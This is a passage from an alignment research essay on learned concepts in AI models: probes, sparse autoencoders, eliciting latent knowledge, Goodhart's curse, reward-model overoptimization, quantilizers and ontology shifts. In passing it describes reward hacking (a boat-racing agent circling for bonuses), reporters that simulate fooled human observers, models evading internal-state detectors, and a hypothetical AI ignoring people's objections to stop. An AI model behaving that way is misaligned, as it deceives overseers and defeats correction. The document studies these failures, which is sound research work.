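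They also offer a way to predict where a probe will fail. The usual measure of whether two probes point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them. This explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes carried over from one dataset to another. An activation in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions, but the activations in this study varied substantially along fewer than 100. Two probes can therefore look very different because they disagree about dimensions that make no difference to any verdict. Ying and colleagues instead weighted each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data, their measure is

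$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

and it explained 98% of the variation. Calculating $\Sigma$ doesn't require labels, so a developer could use this to find out whether two probes will disagree on a new set of cases. It can't tell them which of the two is right.

### Features with gaps

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but their training can produce a feature that seems to represent a simple concept yet fails to activate on some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. For example, a feature that seems to detect words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" represents the first letter instead.

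This happens because training penalises having many units active at once. Suppose a model represents a famous diamond, the Koh-i-Noor, by adding a direction $u$ for "diamond" to a direction $v$ for this particular stone, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose also that the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the units' activations. An autoencoder with one unit for each direction would set both units to 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "Koh-i-Noor" unit used the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, setting that unit alone to $\sqrt{2}$ would also reproduce $u+v$ exactly, for a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the version in which the "diamond" unit is inactive on the Koh-i-Noor.

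Labelled examples are unlikely to reveal such a gap. If one mention of diamonds in 100,000 is about the Koh-i-Noor, there is a 99% chance that a thousand random mentions will include none about it. Automatic labelling is no better, because it relies on passages that activate the unit, and the gap consists of passages that don't. The coffee feature in Llama 3.1 that didn't activate on "ristretto" and "portafilter" may have such a gap, though the model might instead have learned less about rare words.

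The gap is in the autoencoder's dictionary. The model's activations still contain the "diamond" direction, so a probe trained directly on them might cover the Koh-i-Noor. But if developers used the autoencoder's unit as the target of a search, the resulting AI would guard every diamond except the most famous ones.

### What interventions add

Interventions such as steering can rule out correlates that don't affect the model's behaviour, which probes can't do. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along their truth directions. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth usually helped slightly, while steering along the general direction made the model slightly worse. They suggest that the model uses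 the specific directions and that the general one may be only their sum. If so, the general direction would be useful for detecting falsehoods but a poor choice for controlling the model. The effects were small, though, and the questions covered only factual knowledge, so the general direction might do better on a wider test.

Interventions can also mislead, because they can put the model into states that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention each produced activations that differed from natural ones. It cites experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

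One precaution is to copy values from real inputs instead of making them up, as in the interventions Geiger and colleagues describe. But even if each value is natural, the combination may not be. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, well outside the circle.

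Another of their examples shows how an edit can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. A tiny network sorts inputs into classes A and B. It adds up the outputs of three units, and a positive total means A. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The natural activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and for class B they are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit outputs zero for all four. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$. The first B activation becomes $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$, and the network classifies it as A. But the other two units output zero, so the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which plays no part in how the network normally classifies A.

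An edit of this kind can also look harmless in every test but change the answer in an untested case. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context input to the network, the same edit produced A in some contexts and the third class in others, even though those contexts alone would not have produced the third class. Researchers would have to test every possible context to be sure of catching such effects.

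An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which the edited activation is unusual, because the edit then has the same effect on the output as a natural activation. Grant and colleagues also reduced the difference between edited and natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter language model by penalizing it, without making the intervention less accurate. They admit they have no general method for telling harmful differences from harmless ones.

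Interventions on a model's internal patterns are most limited when two concepts have always occurred together, which is also when developers need them most. Suppose every sparkling stone a model has encountered had a diamond lattice. Ordinary examples can't show whether a pattern inside the model represents the sparkle or the lattice, so a researcher might strengthen the sparkle pattern, weaken the lattice pattern, and see which one the model's answers follow. But this puts the model in a state it has never been in before. Its answer might show which concept it uses, or it might be a side effect of that unfamiliar state.

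Even a successful intervention is consistent with more than one explanation of what the model is doing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that a network may fit a proposed algorithm without carrying it out, and cite a proof that several algorithms can fit the same circuit.

Sun and Toneva have a partial remedy, which they tried on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them, but their internal representations differed by procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between networks that sorted in different ways and only 0.01 between networks that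 sorted and networks that counted. But this worked because Sun and Toneva had built networks that they knew followed each procedure. Nobody knows how to build a network that certainly uses the human concept of intention, so there is no such network to compare a language model with.

### Which separating cases people can construct

People can construct a case that separates a concept from a correlate if they have thought of the correlate and can determine the right answer without relying on it. Negated sentences, a zirconia and Alice's random opinions all meet these conditions. For a user's intention, developers could set up tasks where the user's typed request differs from what they told a third person they wanted, or where a result looks good at first but has a planted flaw. A model that tracked the user's first reaction would then give the wrong answer.

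Christiano and colleagues consider how well this approach could work in the vault example. One person could operate the machinery, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer, which distinguishes it from the direct translator.

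It doesn't rule out a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would answer correctly for every trick a person could invent, and would fail only if the AI used something people don't understand, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors.

Developers could next use AI assistants to teach people more, so that the operator can invent better tricks and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The AI guarding the vault would then still know things that its overseers had no practical way to learn.

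"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, even if science would never have arrived at it. But that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to label anything.

After each improvement, the remaining correlate is the belief of a better-informed observer, which agrees with the truth more often. If the AI knows only slightly more than its overseers, that belief may well be close enough to the truth. Christiano and colleagues don't accept this as a solution, because they want a method that still works when the AI knows far more.

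Developers could also record what a probe indicates about an open question, such as whether a drug will work, and label the case after the trial. The probe can't have learned the answer from people if nobody knew it. But people can never check the answers to some questions, including whether a well-hidden theft took place and what someone would want after ideal reflection.

For those, developers can only try to make training favour the intended concept over correlates that fit the data equally well. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator uses only the plan and the video, so it should ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible after watching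 the video. Its answers don't depend on where the diamond is, even though they change whenever the state does.

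## What happens when a slightly wrong concept is optimized hard

Suppose developers choose their examples well and find a concept that agrees with the intended one on nearly every case they can check. In Wentworth's proposal, they would then search for the plan that best satisfies that concept. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of search turns small errors into large ones, an effect he calls Goodhart's Curse.

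The name "Goodhart's curse" combines two older ideas. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, when IBM paid its programmers for each line of code, the number of lines became a worse measure of what they had achieved. The optimizer's curse is that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value has probably picked an overestimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

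Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the AI's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The best-looking good option will look worth about $12. Each bad option has about a 37% chance of looking better than that, so the AI will choose a bad one roughly nine times out of ten. Its estimate for that option will typically be around $100, but choosing it will lose $20.

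The bad options score highest because the AI's estimates of them are so uncertain. A concept is also least reliable on cases unlike the examples it was learned from, so a search for the highest score tends to move away from familiar cases. The search finds larger errors as it considers more options.

A stand-in for a goal can look good because achieving the real goal also scores well on it. If an AI uses smiles as a stand-in for happiness, making people happy would produce more smiles. But filling the world with microscopic smiley faces would produce vastly more, without making anyone happy.

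*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a measure and a goal. A jeweller who wants diamonds and buys whatever sparkles most could run into all four. The stone that sparkles most probably does so partly because of where the lamp is (regressional Goodhart). Sparkle may be a good sign of diamond among ordinary stones, but the most sparkling object anyone could make may be something the jeweller has never handled (extremal). Polishing glass makes it sparkle more but doesn't turn it into diamond (causal). Once suppliers learn that the jeweller pays for sparkle, they will bring cubic zirconia (adversarial).

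Manheim and Garrabrant think any inexact measure has the regressional problem. The other three problems depend on the situation. A retargeted search could easily have the extremal and causal problems, since it looks for unusual plans and then acts on them. The adversarial problem requires an agent with a different goal, such as a proposer whose only goal is a high score from its grader.

### The same correlation with opposite results

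Let $V$ be how good an outcome is for people, $X$ the error in the AI's concept, and $U=V+X$ the score the AI gives the outcome. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, $V$ with variance 1 and $X$ with variance 0.25. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u=0.8u.$$

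On average, a fifth of any high score is error, but a higher score still means a better outcome. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random options has an average $V$ of 2.9, and the highest-scoring of a million has 4.3. With a perfect measure, the figures would be 3.2 and 4.9, so the error lowers average $V$ by about 11% however hard the AI searches. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a similar example and says that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse.

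In this example, $U$ and $V$ have a correlation of 0.89. A hypothetical variation has the same correlation but a very different result. In it, the error is zero for all but one option in a million, and for those rare options it is in the hundreds, up or down. If its typical size there is 500, its variance is again 0.25. The best of 1,000 options has an average $V$ of 3.2, because 1,000 options will almost certainly include no errors. But 100 million options will include about fifty with a huge upward error, and the AI will pick one of those with the largest errors. That option's $V$ is no better than average, so the average $V$ of the AI's choice falls from 3.2 to about zero.

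This is a crude version of a heavy tail. An error has a heavy tail if large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, or formally if $e^{sx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $s>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under some technical conditions

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

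If the AI accepts only options with a high enough score, it does no better than choosing at random. A very high score can come from an exceptionally good outcome or an exceptionally large error. Suppose an error of 20 occurs once in a billion options. If the value $V$ is normally distributed with variance 1, even a value of 10 occurs only about once in $10^{23}$. Nearly all the options that score 20 will then have ordinary values and very large errors.

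El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked through several combinations of tails for the true goal and the error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In one, the true goal lies between 0 and 1, and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal rises at first, then falls back to its original level. With an exponential error, which has a lighter tail, the goal stops improving but doesn't get worse. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, even very strict selection works well, because the highest scores mostly come from outcomes that are exceptional on the true goal.

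They also offer a rule of thumb for when selection may start to do harm. At a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from the case with a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error. In the normal example above, selection never becomes harmful, even though the correlation is 0.89. Even when the goal and the error both follow power laws, the harm can start much later than the rule implies. In one calculation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it began at about one option in four million, rather than the one in 256 given by the rule.

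The encouraging results for light-tailed errors assume that the error is independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues show how easily the results can fail without that assumption. Let $V$ be normal with variance 1, and let the concept be exactly right about any outcome with $V$ above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outcomes in between, it has a normal error with variance 4. This error is unbiased and has a light tail, but a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre outcome with a large error than from an outcome whose value is really 10. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields mostly mediocre outcomes. They give the limit of $V$ as zero, but it should be 1, because mediocre outcomes with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, further optimization stops helping.

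Selection can also do worse than random choice when the error depends on the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a heavier tail for worse outcomes, and the expected value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown. The measure used to rank the system's settings accurately reflects what the user likes but understates how quickly those tastes drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the setting ranked highest by the measure scored 986.

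### A direction that is slightly off

Errors in a concept can be systematic as well as random. The following example is invented, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose developers want to move the world in a certain direction, and each unit of movement that way adds one unit of value. The direction they find in the model has a cosine of 0.95 with the intended one, which makes it about 18 degrees off. If the AI moves a distance $t$ along it, the world moves $0.95t$ in the intended direction and about $0.31t$ sideways, changing things that nobody meant to change. Let the harm be the square of the sideways movement. The total value is then

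$$0.95t-(1-0.95^2)\,t^2=0.95t-0.0975t^2.$$

At $t=1$, this is 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect concept. It peaks at 2.31 near $t=4.9$ and turns negative past $t=9.7$. At $t=20$, it is −20, while a perfect concept would achieve 20. Developers who tested the concept only with small movements would see a modest shortfall and might reasonably conclude that it was good enough.

A better match postpones the problem. With a cosine of 0.99, the value peaks at 12.3 at about $t=25$, more than five times the previous peak. But past $t=50$, the AI would again do more harm than good.

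The curve has this shape because harm is assumed to grow with the square of the sideways movement. That is reasonable for things already near their best level, such as the temperature of a room, where a small change hardly matters and a large one can kill. If harm grew only in proportion to the sideways movement, the AI could keep going indefinitely, unless each unit of sideways movement destroyed more than about three units of value. So the angle between two concepts is not enough to decide between Grace, who expects small errors to stay small, and Yudkowsky, who doesn't.

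One comment on the Arbital page suggests why differences between two people's values might be less dangerous than differences between a person's and an AI's. The commenter's intuition was that an agent optimizing a friend's values instead of the commenter's own would still behave fairly robustly, because the two friends have learned similar high-level concepts and only weight them differently. If this is right, a person who cares a bit more about comfort than you do still wants something you recognise as comfort, while a model with a distorted concept of comfort might optimize for something nobody would choose.

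### Pushing on real concepts

To test what an image classifier had learned, researchers at Google in 2015 started with random noise and adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for a category, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. The pictures produced for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training images might never have included a dumbbell without someone holding it.

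Grace's portraits did not involve this kind of search. The arms are a fairly mild error, and anyone could tell what the pictures showed. The experiment also suggests that before using a concept as a target, developers could usefully generate cases that satisfy it as strongly as possible and check what else appears.

Strong steering can also have unintended effects. In 2024, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet along features related to social bias. Moderate steering changed the model's answers without much loss of general ability, but stronger steering reduced that ability. Steering some features also affected kinds of bias with no obvious connection to them. The comic-villain style that came with GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature was a similar side effect.

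These results look like the curve in the geometric example, but the cause may be different. Lost ability or garbled text may only mean that strong steering has put the model into an unnatural state. A search that uses a concept to judge plans wouldn't put the model into such a state, so these failures are weak evidence about how that search would behave. The unintended effects on other biases are more relevant. In some experiments that trained models against detectors of their internal states, the models learned to evade the detectors while keeping the behaviour.

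### Reward models

The best evidence comes from reward models, which are networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A reward model therefore amounts to a learned concept of a good answer. Developers train a language model to score highly on it, which optimizes hard for that concept.

Asking people to judge every result would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

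With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. To measure how hard they had optimized, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score for best-of-$n$ closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

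which is the same shape as in the geometric example, with $d$ in place of $t$. The researchers had chosen this formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces $d$ inside the brackets, so the decline is more gradual.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so allowed more optimization before the decline. More training data also helped. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy sooner or more than a smaller one did, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

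"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal outside the range of its training data, since independent, normally distributed errors would have kept the gold score rising. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so when answers are already far too long. The researchers don't think their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to models that are.

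*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

To look for heavy tails directly, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models. They used one of the models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model as well. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal, although Starling's was ambiguous for random text. They also searched for text that Starling would score extremely highly, but the best they found scored only modestly higher than usual. Making the chat model produce this text 1% of the time would have raised its average score by about 0.03. It would also have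 caused a KL divergence of 13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is more than choosing the best of a million responses would cause.

A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. If the errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues found probably came from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, though they acknowledge that the two groups' reward models may have had different tails. Either way, a developer who measured only the tail could miss the problem.

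Two more recent papers ask how good a concept has to be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat each response's true value as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

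where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, the data no longer contain enough information to guide the search, so more optimization can't raise this limit. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, for example, would roughly double it if $p$ were close to 1.

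In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain did grow about this slowly. A logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the general trend. The trend suggests that collecting more labels is not a promising way to make a concept safe to maximize. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimizes outcomes over a large enough space leads to catastrophe with high probability.

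Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training with a more accurate judge can give worse results. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, whose judgments were treated as correct. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality, according to the gold model.

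The problem is especially clear in a pair of reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters, one trained and one untrained. Training raised accuracy on the fixed set from 60% to 83%. The writer that learned from the trained judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The writer that learned from the untrained judge never rated as high, but it was at 542 at that step. A developer who kept optimizing that long would therefore have been slightly better off with the less accurate judge.

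Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Their gold model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. But they cite several papers from 2024 and 2025 that also found that accuracy on fixed data poorly predicts results under optimization. Probes are usually tested by their accuracy on held-out examples, which has the same limitation.

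### Optimizing less

One possible remedy is to optimize less. The best-known proposal for this is the quantilizer, from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of them. With $q=0.01$, it picks from the top 1%.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

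$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one in a million of the person's possible actions would be catastrophic, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will choose a catastrophic action at most once in 10,000 times. Developers don't need to know how harmful an action would be or what kind of tail the error has, as long as the base distribution is safe enough.

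The guarantee is useful only when a quantilizer optimizes weakly. Finding an action that a person would think of once in a billion attempts requires $q=10^{-9}$, and then the bound allows the quantilizer to choose a catastrophe every time. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, because an AI that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make some sequences of actions ten billion times as likely as they would be if a person were choosing. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people could nearly do themselves, which probably don't include the tasks that people most want a superintelligence for.

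Yudkowsky objects that a definition of mild optimization could have a loophole that permits a lot of optimization, and that a powerful search may find it. He accepts that a version that works most of the time could prevent some disasters. The objection seems weaker against quantilizers than against vaguer proposals, because their rule is short and their bound is a theorem. The most likely loophole is in the base distribution. For example, a model of human behaviour might give too much probability to a plan that no person would carry out.

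### Staying near known cases

Developers could also keep the AI close to cases where they have checked the concept. For example, a vault-filling AI might use only manufacturing processes that gemmologists have approved. Restricting the options can work very well. An AI that maximizes its score in the video game *Breakout* learns to play well because there is hardly any bad way to get a high score. But in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, a similar AI drove in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race.

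In language models, the usual version is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It kept the model from going as far past the peak but didn't raise the peak.

A KL penalty may not keep the model safe if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives an absurd answer once in ten million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training raises its frequency to once in a thousand, the average score goes up by about 10. The KL divergence is still below 0.01 nats, much less than the 0.19 nats for picking the higher-scoring of two responses. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed reward, some model gets an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the original.

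Capping the score of each answer would prevent this failure. Capping the average score wouldn't, because the absurd answer is such an easy way to reach the cap. But caps can distort a goal that does have extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if every loss beyond some size counted the same.

Yudkowsky's objection to conservative strategies is similar to his objection to mild optimization. Someone has to define what counts as close to a known case, and a search may find plans that meet the definition but not its purpose. For example, an approved process might make real diamonds in the laboratory but something else when the AI runs it at a thousand times the scale. The objection seems right, but a restriction still helps if it leaves far fewer errors for the search to find.

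Developers can also move the boundary by checking new cases during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels each time, raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. The extra rounds don't reduce the regressional part of the error, and they require people who can judge the new cases.

### Being unsure about the concept

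The third remedy is to make the AI treat its concept as an estimate. In the example with ten options, an AI that correctly assigned a standard deviation of $100 to its estimates of the bad options could discount them heavily and choose a good option instead. For a learned concept, this correction favours cases near the training examples, where estimates are more certain. But it works only if the AI measures its own uncertainty accurately. If it assigned a standard deviation of $2 to all ten estimates, it would make the original mistake.

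Yudkowsky's main objection, which Arbital sets out in detail, is that the AI is uncertain about $T$, the formal target its developers defined, rather than about $V$, what people really value. As the AI learns, its current estimate of $T$, $U$, gets closer to $T$. But if the developers made a mistake in defining $T$, $U$ will never get closer to $V$.

In his example, developers define $T$ as whatever human brains want in some technical sense. At first, the AI has little information about brains, so it learns about $T$ from what people say and stops when they object. Later, it scans a brain in detail and works out that giving everyone heroin would best satisfy the definition. When people shout at it to stop, it carries on, because it is no longer uncertain about $T$ and their objections give it no new information.

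Developers could try to make the AI permanently unsure about $T$. But if no evidence can change its beliefs about $T$, it will have no reason to listen to objections. And an AI cautious enough to avoid every outcome that might be bad under some plausible set of values may never do anything. Yudkowsky expects developers would then turn off the caution in cases that seemed safe, which brings back the problem of defining those cases.

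This objection is strong against uncertainty as a permanent solution. It is less decisive against a system that developers use for a limited period, on tasks where the system is still highly uncertain about the right things. It also depends on $T$ being wrong. If Turner's concern for his brother works because "whatever my brother values" is the right target, as suggested earlier, then $T$ and $V$ are the same in that case.

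### Measuring the tails

Researchers could find out what kind of error a particular concept has by asking people to judge the outcomes that score highest on it, without showing them the scores. They would do this for the best of 100 generated outcomes, the best of 10,000 and the best of a million, and then for outcomes found by searching directly for high scores. Plotting people's judgments $V$ against the concept's scores $U$ would show whether further optimization still helps.

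With independent normal errors, the points should follow a straight line, like the one with a slope of 0.8. With independent heavy-tailed errors, $V$ should rise and then drop back to the average. If $V$ drops below the average, the errors must depend on the value of the outcome, and maximizing the concept does harm. A test of the scores alone, such as the one by Kwa and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases.

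Random samples aren't enough to rule out rare failures. If researchers judged 30,000 samples and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than about once in 10,000 samples. A search through millions of options could still find hundreds of failures. The direct search for failures is therefore the most important part of the test, and it should be at least as strong as the search that will use the concept.

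For a concept that passes, the result would support Grace's view, because more optimization still improves the outcome at the strengths tested even though the match is imperfect. If the curve turned down early for most concepts, even those that are highly accurate on ordinary cases, Yudkowsky's view would be much more plausible. Comparing "diamond" with "what the user intends" would also show whether the curve turns down sooner for reflective concepts.

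The test needs people who can tell good outcomes from bad ones, including the strange outcomes that a search produces. The experiments with gold models avoid this requirement by using another network's scores as the standard for what is good. In the vault with the tampered camera, human judges would see a diamond on the screen and rate the plan highly, so a concept that tracked their beliefs would appear to have no error.

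## Whether a match survives as the model learns more

A concept can pass every test available today and still fail as a goal later, because the model keeps learning. Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible. In its model of the world, everything consists of atoms, and diamond is carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then it learns quantum field theory, in which the basic objects are fields that fill all of space. The goal still refers to atoms, but the agent's best model of the world no longer has a variable for them. The agent has gone through an ontology shift, meaning it has replaced the objects and variables it uses to model the world.

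*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on the problem, describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent's model of physics changes, this goal may have no definite meaning, and the agent can't plan until it has one. An agent could avoid this by having a goal about its own sensory inputs, which are defined the same way under any model of physics. De Blanc found that unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead.

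In Wentworth's plan, the match could fail even if the model learned no new physics. Any further training changes the weights that produce the model's activations, so the pattern the search aims at could come to represent something else. Developers would have to find the concept again each time they retargeted the search.

### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc proposed translating the goal into the new ontology. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. Let $U$ give the value of each old state, and let $\phi$ give, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The value of a new state is then the average of $U$ over the old states, weighted by $\phi$.

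To choose $\phi$, he also used a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new models' predictions for the effect of action $x$, $A_0$ and $A_1$ their predictions for what the agent observes, and $D$ the KL divergence. As de Blanc describes it, the method chooses the maps that minimise

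$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search for the maps ten times and kept the best result. The new ends match the old ends, the second and fourth places match the old second and third, and the middle place is split almost evenly between those two. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other place gets zero, which is what most people would want.

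This goal is easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached the right end. Suppose its goal had instead been to stand in the second place from the left. In the old corridor, that is also the place two steps from the right end, so no example from there could have distinguished the two goals. In the new corridor these are different places, and only the person who set the goal knows which they meant. De Blanc's map gives full value to the second place and about half to the middle one, so the agent would go to the wrong place if the person had meant "two steps from the right end".

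The search found several local optima, so another set of runs might have given the agent a different goal. Translating the middle place from one model to the other and back recovers it only 28% of the time, although De Blanc thought that translating a state this way nearly recovers it. He called the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

Diamond itself can raise the same difficulty. Lonsdaleite, a mineral found in some meteorites, also consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four neighbours, but in a different arrangement. An agent whose old ontology had one state for both minerals would have two states in its new one. If the minerals looked and behaved alike as far as the agent could tell, de Blanc's method would give both of them full value. Someone buying a diamond ring might not value lonsdaleite as much, and the old ontology doesn't determine whether the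 buyer or the method is right.

### What natural latents guarantee over time

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem was partly motivated by the question of when a scientific concept will carry over into later theories, as Newtonian gravity does into general relativity. The theorem can be applied to a single model by treating the model today and the same model after more learning as two agents. If today's concept is a natural latent and the later model still makes the same predictions about the two parts of the world involved, then the later model's explanation of those parts still determines the concept, even if the rest of the model has changed.

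This handles de Blanc's thermostat-like agent fairly well. At ordinary temperatures, the old and new physics make nearly the same predictions about two regions of a gas, so the temperature should still be recoverable after the shift.

The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor, because the old model predicts that three steps will take the agent from one end to the other and the new one predicts four. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds allow for a latent that is only approximately natural, but not for models that disagree about the observations. An agent usually replaces an ontology because the new one predicts better, so the theorem leaves out many of the shifts that matter. It may still cover familiar cases, where the predictions haven't changed, but those don't include a diamond agent using its new physics to make stones in ways nobody has tried.

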